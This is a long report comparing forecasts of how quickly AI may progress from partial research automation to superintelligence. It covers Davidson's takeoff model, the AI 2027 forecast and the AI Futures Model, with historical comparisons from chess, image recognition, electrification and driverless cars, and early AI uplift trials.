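Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimates how long AI will take to get from being readily able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being readily able to do every one. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020 and requires enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. He admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could carry AI past 5%, and at 50% AI would already be transforming the economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if businesses used it wherever it was profitable.

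The basic calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude (10,000 times as much), but he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

The evidence for this guess is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which suggests five orders of magnitude. A comparison with brain sizes suggests about two orders of magnitude. Davidson extrapolates, in a step he calls heroic, that a brain ten times as large would add some 120 IQ points, and a model ten times as large might need a hundred times as much training compute. The distance could also be shorter because companies find it hard to automate only part of a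 job, so AI might have to be nearly good enough for the whole job before it is useful for any of it.

The speed depends on how fast software improves and how fast computing power per dollar and spending on the largest training run grow. Davidson expects that, without any help from AI, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by about 0.4 once companies can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips that they devote to one training run. At an average of 0.5, four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A fuller simulation that includes more of the obstacles to raising investment gives twelve years.

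AI's contribution then cuts the twelve years to five. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* represents the feedback loop with three production functions, for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. At each time step, the size of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the output of all three functions determines the size of the next run.

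In a simplified version of the model, automating a share x of research tasks multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x), the most that Amdahl's law would allow. If AI labour on the automated tasks becomes almost unlimited, output can be multiplied by up to the cube of that factor. Automating half of the tasks therefore makes research between two and eight times as productive. A 3x AI would correspond to automating between 31% and 67% of research tasks, and a 10x AI to between 54% and 90%. The period Davidson measures therefore starts before 3x AI, at least if the tasks counted are research tasks.

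Davidson ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median time from 20% to 100% of tasks in the whole economy was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. For tasks in hardware and software research alone, the median was 4.3 years. It was longer because Davidson assumes research is somewhat easier to automate, so AI passes the 20% mark there earlier, when it still adds little to the pace of progress. After adjusting by eye for sudden breakthroughs and for delays left out of the model, he kept a median of three years for the economy and estimated five years for research.

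These times depend heavily on how much training AGI requires (AGI here means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional). If AGI needs only a hundred times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far, and current AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, the distance from 20% to AGI must be less than two orders of magnitude. Companies could also cover that distance faster, because the largest training run would still use a small share of the world's AI chips when AI passed the 20% mark, and they could scale up quickly by increasing that share. In Davidson's simple calculation without AI automation, increasing the share covers one order of magnitude, and each of the others takes about two and a half years. Two orders of magnitude then take two and a half years, four take seven and a half, and six take twelve and a half. The model therefore tends to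 predict a fast takeoff if AGI arrives early.

Davidson expected less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, by which he means AI that very significantly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. His main reason is that AGI would multiply research effort on software more than tenfold, and software efficiency already doubles about once a year. At ten times that pace, efficiency would double ten times in a year, a thousandfold gain, if improvements didn't get harder to find. But for the algorithms that train AGI, his model uses a more cautious doubling time of two and a half years. At ten times that slower pace, software would become only sixteen times as efficient in a year, which makes the estimate of under a year much less secure.

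Later results differ mostly in the date of AGI. The report's median was 2043, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, with a median takeoff of 3.6 years. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The same data should also shorten the estimated takeoff. At the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, effective compute rises twelve- to fifteenfold a year, so it grows by four orders of magnitude in about three and a half years even without acceleration from AI. This assumes that companies can keep raising their spending at the recent rate.

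The main weakness of Davidson's model is that nobody knows how much more training AI needs to go from performing a fifth of all tasks to performing all of them, and better data on compute cannot fix this. The model also assumes that 2020 algorithms would have produced AGI given enough compute. If AGI needs a new kind of algorithm, or data that companies don't have, the calculation leaves out the actual obstacle.

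Epoch AI's GATE model builds on Davidson's but concentrates on the automation of the whole economy. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes software research in GATE as growing with the share of world output invested in it, so better software does not directly supply more researchers. This weakens the feedback loop and slows the takeoff. GATE also limits software to 10,000 times its present efficiency by default, while Davidson's limit is a trillion times. Under GATE's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. Neither GATE's developers nor Davidson claim that their models predict well what happens near or after full automation.

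### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote their takeoff forecast to explain how the *AI 2027* scenario gets from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. They have since replaced it, but its method is easy to follow and shows where very short intervals come from.

Their starting level is the superhuman coder, an AI that matches a company's best programmer but works 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. The superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all research work. The superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice as large as that person's lead over the median researcher there. Superintelligence has this kind of advantage in every cognitive task, so it is close to what Greenblatt calls very generally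 superhuman AI.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the "human-only years", the time the company's human researchers would need to reach the next level if they could not use the AI they had just built and got no more chips. They divide this by a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster software improves with AI than with human researchers alone, to get the calendar time. Unlike research labour acceleration, the multiplier already accounts for scarce compute.

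| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier, start to end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (but a 15% chance of 0) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Take the second row. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the 19 years of work would take 0.76 years, or about nine months. If it were 250 from the beginning, they would take four weeks. In the forecast, the multiplier rises exponentially as the work advances, which gives

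(19/25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln(250/25) = 0.76 × 0.39 ≈ 0.3 years.

The whole step therefore takes between three and four months, as it would with a constant multiplier of about 64. The three medians in the table add up to nine months, but the forecast's median for all three steps together is about a year because each step could take far longer than its median.

The last step involves five times as much work as the one before it but takes about half as long, because the forecast assumes that the multiplier keeps climbing. If the multiplier stayed at 25 once the company had a superhuman AI researcher, the remaining 114 human-only years of work would take more than four and a half years, compared with less than six months in the forecast.

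The figure of 19 years is based on a few guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a company has accumulated ten years' worth of research when AI matches its median researcher, and that people would need another five years to bring AI to the best researcher's level. That increases accumulated research by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is defined as twice as large, so accumulated research must grow by half twice more, to 22.5 and then 33.75 years, which adds about 19 years. If the first gap takes ten years instead of five, the same rule gives 60 years for the second, and the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher lengthens from less than four months to eleven. The 80% range for the 19 years is 2.3 to 380 years.

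The multipliers are based on small surveys and more guesses. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways abundant coding labour would help, such as smaller experiments and fewer bugs, and multiplied the gains. They got 5.8, which they rounded down to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and used 25 instead, which is close to the results of two other methods based on surveys.

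In one of these surveys, eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median one. Their median estimate was 6.25 times. In another, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. Their median estimate was 60% of normal speed, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 40% because work at the leading AI companies probably needs more compute.

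In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. The forecast also treats the multipliers as certain and assumes the company gets no more chips, which makes failed takeoffs last too long. Three professional forecasters who estimated the time from superhuman to superintelligent researcher gave a median of one year, about three times the simulated figure.

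Greenblatt expects 3x AI to come more than a year before very generally superhuman AI. A rough calculation suggests that this holds, though only by a few months, even in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extremely fast. In the scenario, AI makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and the superhuman coder makes it five times as fast in March 2027. Greenblatt estimates that a 3x AI makes software improve 2.5 times as fast. If the speedup grows exponentially at a steady rate between the two dates, it reaches 2.5 around August 2026, about sixteen months before superintelligence arrives in December 2027.

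### The AI Futures Model

The model that replaced this forecast in December 2025 also covers the years before automated coding. It predicts when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, then simulates further research as the company's computing power grows. Its levels are somewhat easier to reach than their counterparts in *AI 2027*. The automated coder must be able to replace a company's coding staff, but it doesn't have to do the work of thirty times as many people at thirty times the speed. The superhuman AI researcher only has to replace a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best researcher.

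Top-expert-dominating AI has a more specific definition here than in Greenblatt's scheme. It could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States, given three months of preparation and the resources of a large technology company. Superintelligence surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional. The AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability into general ability "very rough", so the dates of these last two levels are less reliable than those of the research levels.

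#### Why some runs take months and others stall

Once AI has automated coding, the speed of the simulated takeoff depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Additional coding labour helps less and less because the company can run only a limited number of experiments. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research perhaps 15-fold in the model. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so a company whose taste is five times as good gets five times as much value from the same compute.

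This creates a loop in which better taste increases research effort, effort adds to the stock of research, a larger stock makes software more efficient, and more efficient software gives AI better taste. Lifland describes the loop with two numbers, M and β. M is how many orders of magnitude research effort rises when software efficiency rises by one order of magnitude. β is how many orders of magnitude the stock of research has to grow to raise software efficiency by one. The ratio M/β corresponds to Forethought's r, so progress accelerates without additional chips if the ratio is above 1.

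With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, M is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling of research effort needs 2^(β/M), or about 2.4, times as much research as the one before. Only twice the effort is available, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In 17%, the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* forecast, where each takes about 70% as long as the previous one.

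Such differences add up quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take nineteen months, and nearly all of that time goes into the first few. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, ten doublings take thirteen years. The second kind of takeoff stalls unless the company gets more compute, in which case it proceeds roughly as fast as new chips arrive. Lifland expects growth in compute to slow considerably in the 2030s, so a stall that begins then could last a long time.

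#### What Lifland and Kokotajlo conclude

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. In the AXRP interview, he gave a median of two years for the gap between the two levels, with about a 20% chance of more than ten.

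At the time of the interview, his median dates were about 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for top-expert-dominating AI, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. These forecasts are compatible because they have long tails. In some simulations, the automated coder comes late, and in others the next step takes many years. Together, these cases push the median date of the later level back by more than the typical interval. Subtracting one median date from another therefore tends to overstate the time between levels.

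Kokotajlo gave no comparable percentages in his written forecast. He started from the model's output with his own settings and sketched a distribution by eye, shifting some probability towards faster takeoffs. In the interview, Lifland gave Kokotajlo's medians as 2029 for the automated coder and 2030 for top-expert-dominating AI. These are about a year apart, and the typical interval is probably shorter, for the reason just given. Journalists have sometimes attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo because the project's website originally showed the results with Lifland's settings. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

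Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and he doubts one of its main patterns, that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. Doublings shorten as quickly as in the *AI 2027* forecast in 17% of all simulations, but in about twice that share of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. This is partly because the project assumed that AI's taste tends to improve faster when its coding does. Kokotajlo thinks the opposite pattern is possible. If AI takes longer to reach these levels, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, so a late takeoff could be extremely fast.

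#### The 2026 updates

The biggest change in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update is a new way to predict when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland now give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that the gain above normal speed (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 at the time of the update, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

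The same numbers provide one of the few estimates of the spacing between the lower levels. Coding uplift takes eleven months to rise from 3 to 10 and another five to reach 20. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after an adjustment for one unusually strong model, the rise from 3 to 20 takes eleven months instead of sixteen. However, coding is only part of research, so 3x AI should arrive later than a threefold coding uplift, and the interval from 3x AI to the automated coder should be shorter than these figures suggest.

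The update also made very fast takeoffs less likely. Earlier versions applied every software improvement as soon as researchers discovered it, but a company usually has to train a new model to benefit, and the new version simulates this training. Lifland, however, raised two of his settings for research taste after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. These changes raise M by about 16% if M is proportional to both the speed at which AI's taste improves and the (logarithmic) difference in taste between the best and the median researcher. M would have to rise by 27% from its December value to exceed β. Kokotajlo already assumes that taste improves considerably faster, so M could exceed β in his median case.

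Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, adjusted the time from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI for factors missing from the model. Because AI may automate chipmaking, he capped it at two, five and ten years in a quarter of his simulations each, and set no cap in the remaining quarter. Each simulation also had a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for stages of research that must happen one after another. These corrections are rough, but they show how much of the remaining disagreement concerns factors that the equations leave out.

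All forecasts in the August update assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If governments intervene or companies decide to slow down, the levels could be much further apart.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the complexity of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's own model. Changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The new anchors reduce this problem, since coding uplift, revenue and time horizons all give similar dates with Kokotajlo's settings. However, he chose the settings for all three himself, and the project concedes that its authors may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

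### The intervals and their inputs

The table lists the main results. Its rows cover different ranges of AI capability. For example, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks is a much lower starting point than an automated coder.

| Model | From | To | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 (Open Philanthropy) | 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 100% | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years (80% range) |
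| Davidson, 2023, research only | 20% of tasks in hardware and software research | 100% | 4.3 years | 1.6 to 14.6 years (80% range) |
| Davidson, 2023, rough estimate | AGI | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | None given |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | 3 months to over 70 years (80% range) |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's view (AXRP) | Automated coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | 1.25 years | None given |
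| AI Futures Model, Lifland's view (AI Futures Project and AXRP) | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 2 years | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Coding uplift, Kokotajlo's settings (AI Futures Project) | Threefold coding uplift | Automated coder | 16 months (calculated) | 11 months with faster doubling |

The best-measured inputs are the past growth rates of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and METR's time horizon. Forecasters still have to decide whether each trend will continue. Davidson estimated the returns to hardware and software research from historical data, though he calls his estimate of spending on software research shaky. The AI Futures Project derives β by starting its simulation more than a decade in the past and matching the progress since then.

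Coding uplift can be measured in principle, but Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 combines a controlled study, employees' own reports and another researcher's judgement. Estimates of how much human researchers differ in taste come from surveys of a few people. Davidson's four orders of magnitude, the human-only years, and the uplift or time horizon that corresponds to an automated coder are guesses.

The most important number for a fast takeoff, the speed at which AI's research taste improves, lies somewhere in between. The AI Futures Project originally estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability in other fields. Lifland said in the interview that nobody had publicly studied this speed for research taste itself. P-Zero Research's evaluation is a first attempt, and according to the August update, its preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human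 experts. But the evaluation uses tasks with checkable answers, and much of research taste is choosing a direction long before anyone can tell whether it was right.

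## Historical cases: how machines overtook people and how new tools spread

Forecasters have used other fields as a guide to AI research. In those fields, machines took between three years and half a century to go from beginner level to better than the best human. In chess, human partners could still improve a computer's play for some time after computers surpassed the best human, but eventually they no longer could. This is the clearest known case of people becoming obsolete at something some time after machines surpassed them. Other examples, such as the spread of electric power in factories, show how long a working technology can take to change production.

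### From beginner to better than the best human

The research group AI Impacts has published short case studies of the time machines took to cross the human range.

| Field | Beginner level | Better than the best human | Time | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years | Elo rating |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | At least 30 years | Estimated rank at the start, match results at the end |
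| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | Error rate with five guesses per image |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957 to 2006. It uses Elo ratings, which predict the result between two players from the difference in their ratings. A beginner has about 800 points, and the highest human rating ever recorded is 2882. The start date comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts a program at about 800 in 1957, though Moravec seems to give no source. In 2006, the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov, the best human, was rated 2851. That 51-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 57%. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player overall.

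Chess programs improved at about the same pace before and after they passed the best human. They gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. The last part of the human range is the most relevant to AI research, since Greenblatt compares a 3x AI to a weak junior engineer rather than to a beginner. At the average pace, going from professional level (about 2200) to Rybka's rating would take sixteen years. But progress in chess depended mostly on ordinary computers getting faster, while AI companies have been increasing training compute four- to fivefold a year, so AI could cover the same range in AI research much sooner.

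The dates for Go are less exact. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses for the 1980s, because early programs did not play in rated tournaments. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. A new version then beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace reasons that if the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new version should win at least half of its games against him.

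Image recognition is the only fast case, and its human benchmarks are poor. The test uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and an answer counts as correct if any of five guesses matches the label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes one benchmark from five people, including friends of the staff, whose median error rate was 19%. A neural network achieved an error rate of 15.3% in 2012. The paper's "trained human" benchmark is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had studied the categories, and a network reached 4.5% in 2015. The annotator labelled 1,500 images, so the difference of 0.6 percentage points is about as large as the statistical error.

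ImageNet also rewards knowledge that few people have, such as the names of dog breeds. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* cites a later study that allowed several correct labels per picture and separated living things from objects. In that study, the median human got 99% right and the best model 95%. The three-year figure therefore covers only the time models took to pass one annotator on one test. Image recognition programs had also existed for at least fourteen years before they matched an untrained person.

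AI Impacts (2020) also has histories of draughts, where the crossing took about 38 years (1956 to 1994), and of the video game StarCraft, where AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level. The group's list on *Range of human performance* adds one medical task, the diagnosis of eye damage from diabetes. Most of these are games with fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes them easier to automate than research and easier to measure. The list also leaves out the tasks on which AI has been slowest, because a crossing time can't be measured until machines have crossed the range. Both facts bias the times downwards. AI could still cross the human range in AI research faster than in any of these tasks, because AI companies spend far more on that research than anyone spent on draughts.

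### When the human partner stopped helping

The essayist Gwern Branwen, quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, divides a machine's progress into four phases. A machine is "subhuman", then "human", then "superhuman" once it beats the best person, and "ultrahuman" only once no person can improve its results. A superhuman machine can still lose to a person who uses an equally good machine, as was true in chess for years.

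Kasparov introduced chess between human-computer teams, which players call "centaurs", in 1998, the year after his defeat. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two American amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, used three computers to win an open event in June 2005 against teams of strong grandmasters. Their own chess ability is very unlikely to explain the win. They probably contributed skill in using the programs. Shoresh's *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that teams in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008 outperformed both the best humans and the best machines alone.

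An analysis of the moves gives a more mixed result. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan used a stronger program from 2013 to examine 850 performances by entrants in those tournaments and 849 by computers playing alone. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched the later program's choice of move, but slightly fewer than half of the top places when he ranked them by average error size.

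People stayed useful for longer in games that gave them more time. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) reported some players' view that people no longer added anything at ninety minutes per game, but still did with a day for each move. At thirty or sixty seconds per game, they could add nothing.

The best data come from a 2014 tournament of thirty entrants, played at ninety minutes per game plus fifteen seconds per move. *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, by the tournament director Nickel (2014), reports that after 18 of 29 rounds, teams had scored 53.5 points to 42.5 in 96 games against programs playing alone, or 56%. The teams had the advantage of the white pieces in 54 of these games. With equal colours they would have scored about 54%, a lead of some 30 Elo points, which could easily be luck over 96 games. Their whole lead came from games against the weaker opponents.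 Against one privately developed program on very powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22.

Nickel nevertheless lists several human contributions, such as choosing which lines to analyse deeply, comparing programs that disagreed, and exploiting known weaknesses of the opposing program. Human involvement also took up time and introduced errors. Nickel (2014) reported in *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* that a team won the event by a point. Three years later, in *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of a similar tournament, Ozymandias called the gap between the best teams and the best programs "negligible". Another participant warned that mouse slips and lost connections would now decide events in which nearly every well-played game was a draw.

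People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, a world correspondence champion, describes two wins, one of them from 2017, that he owed to opening ideas the programs of the time had missed. After programs based on neural networks became common, some strong events ended with every game drawn. In the world final that he won, Edwards once spent 37 moves forcing his opponent to advance a pawn, a plan that reached further ahead than the programs could search, but the game was still drawn. He won only two games in that final, one through a clerical error and the other, according to a commenter on *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, because an opponent withdrew.

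On this evidence, humans became obsolete around 2014 in ninety-minute games and around 2020 in games with days per move, eight and fourteen years after Rybka overtook Kasparov's rating. Gwern predicted a date between 2011 and 2020, and The Algorithmic Bridge settles on 2020. The decisive test would be for a champion with all his tools to play a novice using the same program. A commenter in the correspondence discussion proposed this test, but nobody seems to have run it.

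The draws also make the date ambiguous. Chess between near-perfect players appears to end in a draw, so human help can still improve the play without changing the result. AI research has no known ceiling of this kind, so a small human contribution could remain visible for longer.

Greenblatt expected human help to be irrelevant by the time AI beats top experts at everything. In chess, people helped for years after programs had become superhuman, but those programs were superhuman only at choosing moves. They did not prepare openings for a particular opponent or decide which of several programs to trust. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, concludes that the human contribution can move to another part of the task instead of disappearing. Machines later took over that part too, and Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) notes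 that a program now chooses between programs. Chess therefore fits Greenblatt's expectation fairly well, since AI that beats top experts at everything has to be better at the supporting tasks too.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a human contribution may also become "neutral or harmful" as the machine gets stronger. In a company whose AI works many times faster than people, waiting for a person to check each decision would slow the work greatly, even if the person were sometimes right. Gwern claimed that no useful pairing of human and machine would last more than ten years. A reader of avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018) objected that one can't easily generalise from games with limited options and full information. The objection seems right about the number of years, but the order of events (superiority first, obsolescence later) is more likely to carry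 over, because beating a person who works alone is easier than beating one who has the same machine.

### From a working machine to changed production

Chess players could adopt a better program on the day it came out. Most technologies take much longer to change how people work, and factory electrification is the standard example. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to answer economists who wondered why computers had not raised productivity.

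The first central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But owners had little reason to abandon buildings that still worked, and engineers had to learn how to design the new ones. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened, and David attributes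 about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

Radiology is a more recent case. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, although regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for the field. Many of these tools detect a single condition and do worse in hospitals that did not supply their training data. Regulators ask for more evidence before they let software read scans without a doctor, and malpractice insurers are wary of covering such use.

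Radiologists also do much besides reading scans. Mousa cites a study in which interpreting images took up only 36% of their time. At that share, by Amdahl's law, even if AI interpreted images instantly and perfectly, the whole job would be at most 1.6 times as fast. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. So slow adoption caused only part of the delay in radiology, and the rest came from tools that could not yet do the job.

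Much the same is true of driverless cars. In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Google began its driverless car project, which became Waymo, in 2009. In October 2020, 25 years after the drive across the country, Waymo opened the first public service without safety drivers in Phoenix. By the spring of 2025, it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in four urban areas.

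Rare failures explain much of that wait. A car that needs help for 2% of a journey can impress in a demonstration but is useless as a taxi. Even a car that is safe enough is hard to prove safe, because American drivers cause only roughly one death per hundred million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

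Regulation and liability then slowed the spread of self-driving cars that worked. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a little over a year later.

AI research inside a company has few of these obstacles. It doesn't need new buildings for each model or a licence for each use, and when an AI writes faulty code, the staff can usually run it again. The people who build the next system could therefore adopt AI very quickly even if it takes a long time to spread in hospitals and on roads.

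### Whether diffusion sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general forecast on histories like these. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change their work to suit them. Each has its own speed limit. A new model may take months to build, but a hospital or a bank takes years to change its procedures, training and rules, and has good reason to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

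They also doubt that developers can skip the slow part by building a better model in the laboratory. Products become reliable partly through use, as developers learn which failures occur in practice. Driverless cars improved this way, with each expansion providing experience for the next, and safety limited how fast a company could expand. If useful AI in other fields also depends on such experience, slow diffusion will delay the higher capability levels as well as their effects.

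One reply is that software spreads faster than machinery. Scott Alexander's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, argues that individuals, including doctors and lawyers, take up chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. A factory owner in 1900 needed a new building to get the full benefit of electricity, while an office worker needs only a browser. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this reply, pointing out that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people use a tool. In an August 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People can therefore try a tool almost at once and still take years to reorganise their work around it, and most of the economic effect depends more on the reorganisation.

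The more serious reply is that sufficiently capable AI could do the reorganising itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that AI with the abilities of a human employee would be easier to bring into a company than a person. It could read the company's messages and documents within minutes, and its copies could share what any one of them learned. He concludes that adoption has been slow so far mainly because the models still lack important abilities. The histories of radiology and driverless cars partly support him, since limited capability explains much of the delay in those fields.

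Patel's argument is strongest where a lack of skilled labour delays adoption. An AI could plan a new factory layout or connect itself to an old database, but it can't grant itself a medical licence, accept legal liability or make concrete set faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger where law or physical construction causes the delay. They therefore disagree partly about which kind of obstacle is more common, and the answer differs between fields such as advertising and surgery.

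If Patel is right about office work, adoption delays will shrink as AI gets stronger, and businesses could be using top-expert-dominating AI widely before they have finished adapting to a 3x AI. Delays might instead stay long at every level. Even if they lasted only ten years, a quarter of the time electrification took, AI advancing at the forecasting models' median pace would pass every later level before the first had changed most workplaces.

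The older technologies are a poor test of this possibility, because none of them did much to design its own successor. Factories could take forty years to adopt electric motors without anything far stronger appearing in the meantime. Go is a partial exception, since the AlphaGo version that won 89 games out of 100 had learned entirely by playing against itself, but people still designed the program and decided what to build next. In AI research, adoption by the AI company's own staff matters more for reaching the next level than adoption elsewhere, and these staff have early access to each model and a strong incentive to use it.

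## Experiments: how much AI helps with research tasks

How quickly an AI company reaches the next level depends largely on how much AI helps its own staff. Researchers can measure this help, called uplift, in controlled trials. They randomly choose who may use AI, or for which tasks, and compare how long the work takes with and without it. If a task takes six hours without AI and two hours with it, the uplift is 3x. Without randomisation, the comparison would be misleading because people tend to use AI for the tasks that suit it best.

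A trial of this kind could confirm that a company has a 3x AI, and perhaps a 10x AI. To match Greenblatt's definition, it would have to study the company's own staff doing their usual mix of work after several months of practice with the system. The comparison group could use only AI that was available in January 2023. Trials so far have studied other people, tested narrower work or used a different comparison. No uplift trial can confirm a superhuman AI researcher, because an AI reaches that level only when it needs no human researchers. To test for that level, evaluators give an AI a whole research problem to solve alone and compare its result with human researchers' results.

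### Developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known uplift trial between February and June 2025 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers, paid $150 an hour, listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

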